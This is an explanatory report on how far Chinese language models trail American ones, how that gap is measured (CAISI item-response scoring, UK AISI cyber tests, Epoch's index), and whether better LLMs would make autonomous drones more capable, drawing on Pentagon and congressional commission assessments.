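# The US–China Gap in Language Models and AI Reasoning, and What It Means for Autonomous Weapons

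## What is the gap, and where could it matter in an autonomous weapon?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on vast amounts of text, and often images, to produce text, code or instructions. American companies have led the field since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, officials wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap during 2024. (The department, or the Pentagon for short, now also calls itself the Department of War.)

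Both countries are also building autonomous combat platforms (uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels that carry out some combat tasks without a human directing each step). These platforms have less in common with language models than readers might expect from the shared label "AI", so better Chinese language models won't necessarily make Chinese drones more capable. Armed drones could fly, navigate and find certain kinds of target decades before LLMs existed, and most of their software has nothing to do with language.

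### Models, the frontier and the lag

Most people use an LLM through a chat app. Etzioni's *An opinionated glossary of AI* describes ChatGPT as the app a person opens and the LLM as the AI running inside it. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other tools. A military product would need its own surrounding software, so two armed forces could start from the same model and end up with very different systems.

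A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit that answer. The reasoning model works through the lines one at a time, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chooses coffee beans. The extra steps require more computing power for every answer, and they can be irrelevant or repetitive.

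The frontier is the performance of the best models released by a given date, so a model at the frontier today may later fall behind it. Etzioni points out that "frontier" is a name for the handful of most capable models at the moment rather than a technical category.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download and run on their own computers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss from the United States as examples. A company can cut off a customer who uses its closed model over the internet, but it cannot take back weights that someone has already downloaded, and those can be run without an internet connection. Whoever has the weights can also train the model further for a special purpose, although licences differ in what they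 permit.

The lag is the number of months between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. In an invented example, a US model scores 60 per cent on a hard science exam in January and the first Chinese model to reach 60 per cent appears in July, so the lag is six months. If the best US model scores 75 per cent by July, the difference in scores at that point is 15 points. When the best models improve quickly, the difference in scores can grow even if the lag stays at six months. When both countries' models near the top of the exam, the difference shrinks even if the lag does not. For an engineer designing a drone, whether the available model is good enough for the task may matter more than either measure.

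### One drone mission under different degrees of control

Imagine that an army unit learns of a column of enemy tanks halted in a wood twenty kilometres behind the front, and launches an armed drone to attack the tanks.

Under remote piloting, an operator makes every choice, watching the drone's video, picking a tank and flying the drone by radio all the way into it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the attack probably fails.

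For a preprogrammed route, the crew instead loads map points and final coordinates before launch. The drone flies itself and needs no radio link to its crew, but it cannot check whether the tanks are still there, so if they have driven off, it strikes an empty wood. Engineers often reserve the word "automatic" for machines of roughly this kind, which follow fixed procedures and cannot handle uncertainty in their surroundings, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

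In a common arrangement between remote control and real autonomy, the operator marks one tank on the screen, and the drone's software tracks it and completes the attack even if the link drops. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces, classifies this as semi-autonomous because a human selected the target.

In supervised autonomy, the drone searches the wood, recognises the tanks, chooses one and attacks, while an operator watches and can call it off. In full autonomy, the drone does the same, but nobody can intervene. The Pentagon counts both as autonomous weapon systems because the weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Writers outside government more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who can only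 stop one.

Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how the operator describes the target. Under the directive, an operator may select a single tank or a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. A drone ordered to attack a particular column of tanks in a particular wood is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone with identical software is autonomous if ordered to attack any tank of a certain type. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the wording leaves open. A brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether drones that then search for the individual tanks are still attacking the target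 a human chose. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may not last.

The degree of autonomy also depends partly on how people choose to use a weapon. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. But Just Security notes that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. Full autonomy also doesn't require sophisticated software. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters without an operator choosing among them, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It can do this because a radar emits a signal that identifies it, whereas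 tanks in a wood are much harder to recognise.

A 2017 definition from the British Ministry of Defence, quoted by SIPRI, counts a system as autonomous only if it can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action from several. The American definition depends instead on who selects the target. LLMs are more obviously relevant to the British test. A drone that could interpret a commander's intent might still need permission before every shot, while a Harpy can attack without understanding intent at all.

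### The jobs that make up autonomy

For these reasons, SIPRI argues against rating a whole weapon as more or less autonomous. Asking which functions the machine performs by itself is more informative, because a drone that navigates by itself raises fewer worries than one that chooses targets by itself. Engineers commonly sort these functions into sensing, deciding and acting. The tank-hunting drone has six functions.

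| Job | Who or what has usually done it | What an LLM might take on |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving: spotting vehicles in the camera image and working out where they are | Image-recognition software that looks for learned patterns | Describing an unfamiliar scene, or finding an object from a written description |
| Navigating: keeping track of position and choosing a path | Satellite positioning, maps and route-finding software | Following spoken-style directions, such as "along the river to the second bridge" |
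| Steering: holding height, balance and course from moment to moment | An autopilot | Very little, unless a vision-language-action model replaces part of the autopilot's work |
| Coordinating with other platforms: dividing up the wood and the tanks | Algorithms written for groups of drones, or human operators talking to each other | Turning one instruction into tasks for the whole group |
| Planning the mission: setting the order of steps, and what to do if the column has gone | Human staff with planning software | Drafting the plan and revising it |
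| Receiving orders: getting the task into the machine | An operator entering coordinates and settings | Interpreting ordinary language |

Specialised software has long done the first three jobs and much of the fourth. People still do most of the last two, which are the closest to what an LLM already does in a chat window. Machines could plan in a limited way before LLMs. SIPRI contrasts a landmine, which follows a single rule (explode if the weight on it falls within a set range), with the European Meteor air-to-air missile, whose control software compares possible routes and takes the quickest and most energy-efficient one to its target. Meteor's designers fixed its goal and measure of success in advance, whereas an LLM might accept a goal that nobody had programmed, given in the words a commander would use to a subordinate.

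*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses an LLM to plan the movements of a simulated civilian research drone, while other software flies it. The user types an order such as "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters". The LLM receives the order, the drone's current state and a list of nearby objects, which a separate detector has found in the camera image and located in three dimensions. In a single pass, the LLM turns the order into a list of steps. Ordinary software carries out the steps one by one, and an autopilot called PX4 flies the drone. Before each movement, a safety check adjusts any height outside the permitted range to fit within it and blocks any step that would take the drone beyond a set boundary. The LLM is called again only if a step fails. Without the LLM, the drone could still fly, hold its height and detect objects, but someone would have to write the list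 of steps.

Uysal and colleagues chose this arrangement because an LLM that has to approve every movement slows the drone down and may send a mistaken command directly to the controls. They describe three families of design. In the first, which includes their own drone, the LLM makes the plan and conventional software carries it out. In the second, vision-language-navigation models learn to follow free-form directions through places they have not seen before. In the third, vision-language-action models take in images and instructions and output commands for the robot or vehicle, so one network handles perception, decisions and much of the steering. RaceVLA, for example, turns a racing drone's video and a written instruction directly into velocity commands.

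The choice of design affects how much a country's progress in chatbots could help its drones. A planner like the one in *PEACE* uses an off-the-shelf LLM, so engineers could in principle swap in a better one soon after its release. Vision-language-action models need further training on large amounts of data from the particular kind of robot, so a lead in general language models would only partly carry over to them. A country with plenty of flight data and a slightly older LLM might do better than one with a newer LLM but less flight data.

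Where the model runs also matters. An onboard model runs on the drone's computer, while an offboard model runs elsewhere, perhaps in a command vehicle or a data centre, and sends the drone plans or orders. The offboard model can be far larger, but the drone loses access to it when the enemy jams the link. The onboard model keeps working, but its size is limited by the computer a small aircraft can carry and power.

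### From better models to better weapons

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party. PLA leaders expect the next great change in war to be "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is built into the whole force, though the Department of Defense describes the PLA as still working out the theory and doctrine. Most of China's best-known LLMs come from commercial companies. Military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, is supposed to bring such technology to the PLA. The policy moves technology and resources between civilian bodies and the armed forces in both directions.

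The argument that a narrower gap in language models will produce more dangerous Chinese weapons depends on four steps: Chinese models improve, the PLA obtains them, engineers fit them to weapons, and the weapons fight better. Any of the first three can happen without the next.

A higher test score does not guarantee that a model has improved in ways a military could use. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cautions that developers can game narrow tests and that good scores often overstate how a model performs in real use. Obtaining a model may be the easiest step, since the PLA can download open-weight models, including American ones. Using a model throughout an armed force is harder, because it takes computers, trained staff and commanders willing to rely on the output.

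Fitting a model to a weapon means having the model do at least one of the six jobs in an actual combat platform. An LLM that summarises intelligence or drafts orders at a headquarters may be valuable to the PLA without changing what any drone can do. A fair test of the last claim compares a weapon using an LLM with the same weapon running good specialised software. The drone with the LLM would have to find more of the tanks, lose less to jamming, make fewer mistakes about what it attacks, or need fewer operators. Chinese drones could also improve in all those ways without a language model, through better cameras, cheaper production or better image recognition.

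## What has the Pentagon concluded?

Congress has required the Department of Defense to report annually on China's armed forces for twenty-five years. The department released its latest edition on 23 December 2025 and appears not to have released a 2026 edition as of early December 2026. The report's main passage on LLMs is one paragraph on page 64. The executive summary does not mention LLMs, but it lists military AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles among the technologies whose development China is accelerating.

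### The paragraph on language models

The Pentagon wrote that Chinese companies and universities made progress on LLMs and reasoning models in 2024, and that this "narrowed the performance gap" with the American models leading the field. It did not name any models, explain what it meant by performance, or give the size of the gap in months or test points. The statement would be true whether the lag fell from eighteen months to six or from eight months to seven.

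The Department of Defense is more precise on other subjects. It estimates that China's real military spending in 2024 was between $304 billion and $377 billion, 32 to 63 per cent above the announced budget, and the range shows how unsure it is. Throughout the report, it also uses words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" to mark how likely it thinks a judgement is. The sentence about the gap has no such word, so the department evidently regarded the narrowing itself as settled.

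Later in the paragraph, officials name three military uses for LLMs. Just before this paragraph, they list five military applications of AI in which China kept investing during 2024. The lists overlap, but they give no use for LLMs in two of the five areas.

| Military application in which China invested | Use that officials named for LLMs |
|---|---|
| Unmanned systems | None |
| Collecting and analysing intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | None |
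| Help with decision-making | Answering questions |
| Cyber operations | Writing code |
| Information campaigns | Tailoring synthetic content |

The officials gave the three uses of LLMs as examples from a wider range, so the lack of one for unmanned systems doesn't mean they had ruled it out. An LLM that writes code could also help engineers with a drone's software, and one that answers a commander's questions could help plan a drone attack. But the officials mentioned coding in connection with cyber operations, and the paragraph doesn't describe an LLM flying a drone, finding a target or releasing a weapon.

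The Department of Defense also describes Chinese groups using AI in cyber and influence operations. As of 2024, hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had used it to study networks before breaking in, to help trick people into giving them access, and to refine the commands they ran. Spamouflage, an online influence operation linked to China's Ministry of Public Security, had spread AI-generated content. In August 2024, its accounts promoted a fabricated video of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking illegal drugs. Officials did not identify the tools used in these operations, and faking a video requires AI other than a language model. Still, the examples show that Chinese groups were already using AI in two of the areas where officials thought LLMs would be useful.

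The paragraph ends with military-civil fusion. Officials wrote that the PLA has "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems" through conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. The paragraph supports the claim that Chinese models improved, and it describes channels through which the PLA could obtain them. It contains no evidence that engineers had fitted an LLM to a weapon, or that such a weapon would perform better in combat.

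### The judgement on drones

In a chapter on the defence industry, the Department of Defense reports that by 2024 Chinese arms makers were developing AI products for the PLA and delivering some of them. Several military unmanned systems on offer, all still in development, came with claims that AI helped them navigate and coordinate with one another. The department says such systems "generally still require human operators" to load fixed targets in advance, fly the machines by remote control or provide a great deal of other input.

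Most of these machines were closer to the remotely piloted drone in the earlier tank-hunting example, or to the one that flies to preloaded coordinates, than to the drone that searches the wood and picks out a tank. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the officials did not say how many there were.

Much of the officials' evidence came from the Zhuhai Airshow of November 2024, China's main public display of military aircraft. Exhibitors showed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control "loyal wingmen" (uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed one), truck-mounted pods for launching drones, and aircraft with modules for releasing swarms of drones in flight. The officials judged that some of the advertised AI, such as that for the wingmen and the more advanced swarm manoeuvres, had only been promised. The rest already existed but was modest and did only narrow jobs.

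The judgement on page 57 is good evidence of what Chinese firms were advertising in 2024, but weaker evidence of everything the PLA had, because it is based on an air show. Exhibitors have reason to exaggerate because they want to sell, and the officials discounted their claims accordingly, but the PLA has no reason to display its most secret equipment there. Elsewhere in the same chapter, officials had better evidence than advertising. They reported that a large drone called the WZ-9 Divine Eagle had been flying intermittently from an airbase in the South China Sea in December 2024, and concluded that it was "semi-operational". This shows that the aircraft was in some kind of use, but not how much of the flying it did by itself.

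Department of Defense officials wrote that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training, and that the PLA is studying how both sides use them in Ukraine. On page 64, they also wrote that faster and more power-efficient microchips will almost certainly underpin the PLA's concept of using machines to make sense of a battle and unmanned platforms to respond. That passage links better computing to better drones through chips. It doesn't mention language models, though officials discuss them a few paragraphs earlier on the same page.

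The Pentagon's one clear forecast about commercial AI, on page 57, is that it "probably will benefit" the PLA's offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. Officials made no similar forecast there for unmanned systems, which they had discussed a few lines earlier.

### Other official assessments

The previous edition, from December 2024, discussed generative AI as a propaganda tool, in a passage quoted by DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. Chinese military researchers had complained that the PLA lacked people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing material for foreign audiences. Pentagon officials thought generative AI might make up for the shortage, and they named Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei among the companies developing it. A year later, they wrote about a gap with the United States and added coding and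 decision-making to the uses, but both passages concern desk work.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, published its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* in March 2026. The assessment uses information available up to 14 March 2026, more than a year newer than the Pentagon's 2024 evidence, and concentrates on threats over the following year. It includes a section on AI. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the agencies believe China has a coordinated national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. This is a judgement about China's aim, which a country could pursue whether it was six months or three years behind. Influence also depends on sales and diplomacy as well as test scores.

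The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gave Congress a third official view in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, delivered in November 2026. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. One chapter of the report covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to the weights of trained models, and another covers how China gathers and uses data.

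According to Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, the commissioners also found a "substantial" gap. Theirs was in computing power, and they blamed it largely on American export controls. This doesn't contradict the Pentagon's finding, because a developer with fewer or slower chips can still produce a model that scores close to the best if its engineers use their hardware more efficiently. In late 2026, a headline about "the AI gap" would have given opposite impressions depending on whether it referred to computing power or model scores.

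The commission's report also covers why the PLA wants the chips. In *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, 吳 (2026) writes that intelligentized warfare would put AI in weapons, command and control, logistics and the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. 吳 also describes procurement records from 2019 to 2025 that show PLA-linked bodies repeatedly seeking advanced Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. AI development could include work on drones, but it could equally mean software for a headquarters.

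*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the same commission, instead measures Chinese success by how widely people use the models. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the most of any model family there. Popularity on that scale matters commercially, but it is a poor guide to which models are most capable, because people may choose a model for being free and easy to modify even when a better one exists.

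These reports don't give a number for the gap. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser until January 2025, puts the American lead at the frontier at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He was speaking at a university forum in October 2026, almost two years after the period the Pentagon described, so his figure can't be used to quantify the Pentagon's statement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has made its own measurements.

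### How news accounts joined the two subjects

DefenseScoop covered the Pentagon report in the week of its release. The article begins with Beijing catching up in generative AI, whereas the officials had credited companies and universities. It quotes almost all of the report's paragraph on China closing in on American LLMs, and later lists China's military AI investments, with unmanned systems first. All of this is accurate, and the article doesn't claim that LLMs were making Chinese drones better. But it omits the judgement on page 57 that the drones on show mostly still needed an operator to fly them or to set their targets in advance.

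This omission is easy to make because the sentence on investments comes immediately before the paragraph on LLMs, while the sceptical passage about drones is in a different chapter of the report.

The Cipher Brief draws a stronger connection between China's national AI goals and its autonomous weapons. Immediately after giving the intelligence agencies' description of China's aims for 2030, the article says Beijing is deploying autonomous drone programmes "at speed" and building swarms into its doctrine. This suggests much more progress than the Pentagon's account, which describes developmental systems and aspirational claims. Some of the difference may reflect progress since 2024. Still, a national plan to lead the world in AI is not evidence that any particular drone can choose its own targets.

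In August 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave an interview in Washington at an AI event organised by the news site Breitbart. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that US military and economic superiority would be in danger if the country did not lead in AI. The agency's headline made the stronger claim that, according to the Pentagon, China could overtake the United States (*Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне*, 2026). The quoted remarks don't include an estimate of how likely that is or how close China has come, and many people who think the American lead is safe would agree with them. The quotation is also a Russian translation of remarks in English, so its exact wording deserves some caution.

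RIA Novosti then adds a paragraph on Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme to field cheap attack drones quickly and in large numbers. The article doesn't explain how the programme relates to the AI race. Such a programme depends heavily on factories and prices.

### How far the Pentagon's judgement can be trusted

The Department of Defense cites no evidence for its statement about the narrowing gap, so readers can't tell whether it rests on secret reporting, the department's own tests or published leaderboards. Government analysts may know things from intercepted messages, satellites or informants that outsiders don't, and they can't publish most of it. The ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting.

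Secrecy may matter less for LLMs than it usually does. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it against an American one, and independent results are better evidence than an official's unexplained verdict. Intelligence could add information about models that outsiders haven't seen. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap might be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

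Weapons are harder for outsiders to assess than language models, because outsiders can't examine a PLA drone themselves and rarely see one tested against jamming or decoys. Secret intelligence would be most valuable here, but the public version of the passage on page 57 relies on advertising and an air show. Officials may have better evidence that supports the passage, and they may also have evidence of more capable systems that they chose not to reveal.

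Politics could also affect the wording. The preface to the Department of Defense report credits President Trump's leadership with making relations with China stronger than they had been in many years, and it disclaims any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" the country. But the executive summary says China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Political leaders and career analysts probably contributed differently to the two passages. An administration seeking a stable peace with Beijing has a reason to play down Chinese progress, but the department depends on Congress for its budget, which is a reason to play it up. The short, dry paragraph on LLMs shows no sign of either motive, but readers have no earlier draft to compare it with.

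The lack of a published method is a more practical problem, because nobody can repeat the Pentagon's judgement the way CAISI or a university can rerun a test on a newer model and report how much has changed. If the Pentagon states in the next edition that the gap narrowed again in 2025, readers won't know whether it narrowed by more or less than in 2024, or whether officials were still comparing the same things.

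Both passages describe 2024 and were about a year old when published. AI companies release new models every few months, so by the end of 2026 a statement about how close 2024 models were to each other is mainly of historical interest. The passage on aircraft may hold up better, because military aircraft usually take years to develop and a prototype from the 2024 air show may still be a prototype. However, its software could have changed a great deal since then, and the change wouldn't be visible from the outside.

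## How large is the gap, and how is it measured?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese language models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Researchers at Stanford found almost no gap, while some journalists thought the gap was growing. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's leading model of spring 2026 looked about two months behind on the tests its developer published and about eight months behind on the US government's tests.

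### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI (2026) evaluated that model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, alongside several American models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of marking the answers. To compare the models, CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which researchers developed to compare students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats the models as the students and the benchmark tasks as the questions. Simply averaging the percentages would be misleading, because nearly every recent model gets over 90 per cent on some of the mathematics benchmarks, and older models were never tested on some of the newer benchmarks.

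Every model has an ability, θ (theta), and every task has a difficulty, δ (delta). The chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. The chance rises towards 100 per cent the further ability exceeds difficulty, and falls towards zero the further ability drops below it. Under this formula, if one model's ability is higher than another's by a given amount, its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are better by the same factor on every task.

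CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it uses software to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. Because the software estimates difficulty as well as ability, it can compare models that were given partly different tests. For the May 2026 results, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, old and new, in five domains: cyber (attacking and defending computer systems), software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain had equal weight, so the large number of mathematics problems did not favour models that are good at mathematics.

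CAISI reports ability in points, and every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, which means it solves the task about 93 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so anything from about 92 to 95 per cent is plausible.

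On a harder task that V4 solves 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 would almost never fail. The two success rates on the easy task would differ by less than three percentage points, so an easy test can make a large difference in ability look small.

CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting each model's score against its release date, a method detailed in the appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A model belongs to its country's frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from that country. CAISI fits one straight line through the American frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first with reasoning, and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, in months. V4's abilities were similar to those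 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

Straight trend lines suit steady progress, but if American models improve in jumps, the lag can look longer or shorter depending on whether a Chinese release comes just before or just after a jump. The method also gives each model a single overall level of ability, which assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is equally better at everything else. The abilities of recent Chinese models have been much less even.

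### Results from November 2025 to July 2026

In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. This was the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI did not state its lag behind American models in months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent on problems based on a Stanford mathematics tournament, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5. But it solved only 40 per cent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent.

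DeepSeek V4 Pro became the best Chinese model in CAISI's tests in April 2026. It was about eight months behind the leading American models but compared better on price. CAISI found only one American model of similar ability and cost, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were level with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which implies a lag of four months.

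The two months that Chinese developers appear to have made up between April and June may partly reflect a change in CAISI's tests. The May evaluation included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points, but the benchmarks listed for GLM-5.2 included no such puzzles. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, scoring 42 per cent to V4's 44, a difference well within the margin of error.

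The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) obtained similar results for cyber with its own tests. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and V4 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. UK AISI compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but both open models in the newer tests were Chinese.

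The institute's staff gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest required deep expertise. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI's staff also used a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been among the best cyber models even when it was new. UK AISI treats this test as weaker evidence because the institute has few simulations of this kind. Its staff also couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill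 for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. A full run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported its results on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. In the general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less.

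A week later, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different impression. Its main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can from each flaw. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best models achieved it for 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

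Kimi K3 was clearly behind in cyber, but by less than the zero suggests. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the engine or reading memory that should be off limits, and on that measure Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, had scored 57 per cent in CAISI's tests earlier that month. Kimi K3 also completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

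The Arena rankings and the exploit tests can both be right, because they measure different things. People who vote on web pages reward clear, attractive results, which they can judge at a glance. Building an exploit takes a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the attempt.

### Evidence from August to December 2026

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. In April, only four months before GLM-5.3, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model with this ability. Kimi K3, which scored zero out of 41, came only one month before GLM-5.3.

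The Chinese model probably lags by at least four months on this skill, because *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as approaching the American model rather than equalling it. Anthropic has mixed motives. It sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous, but it gains nothing commercially from telling customers that a cheaper rival is nearly as capable as its own model.

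Other testers also found that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward for open models. CAISI's assessment of 17 September ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

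There is less independent evidence on GLM-5.3's other abilities. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Z.ai claimed top-tier programming scores at the launch. FrontierSWE, an outside ranking that uses difficult software projects, partly supports the claim. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth.

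In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the most recent Chinese model on NIST's list of AI notices, where CAISI now appears under a new name, CAISSI. The September assessment covered only cyber, so CAISI's latest overall comparison is still the one for GLM-5.2. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That is about a month more than CAISI's estimate for V4, but it describes a possible future gap.

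### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) concludes in its widely read annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to the survey's figures, reported by Business Today (2026), models from the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and Anthropic's best model was ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

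A percentage like this is hard to interpret because most scales for AI ability have no natural zero. V4's score on CAISI's scale is 37 per cent lower than GPT-5.5's. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the difference would shrink to 20 per cent, but the models' abilities would not change and V4 would still be eight months behind.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a small percentage difference can represent months of progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, 6 per cent below the 154.0 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the month before. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the 9.4-point difference represents about eight months of progress. On this index, a gap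 of 2.7 per cent would represent between three and four months.

Matching DeepSeek-V3.2 to an older American model measures the lag more directly and gives a similar answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, seven and a half months before V3.2 came out. But the margin of error for V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the bottom of that range, V3.2 would only equal o3-mini, which was ten months old when V3.2 came out, and at the top it would be slightly better than o3. Evaluators who quote a lag to the nearest month are usually being more precise than their data allow.

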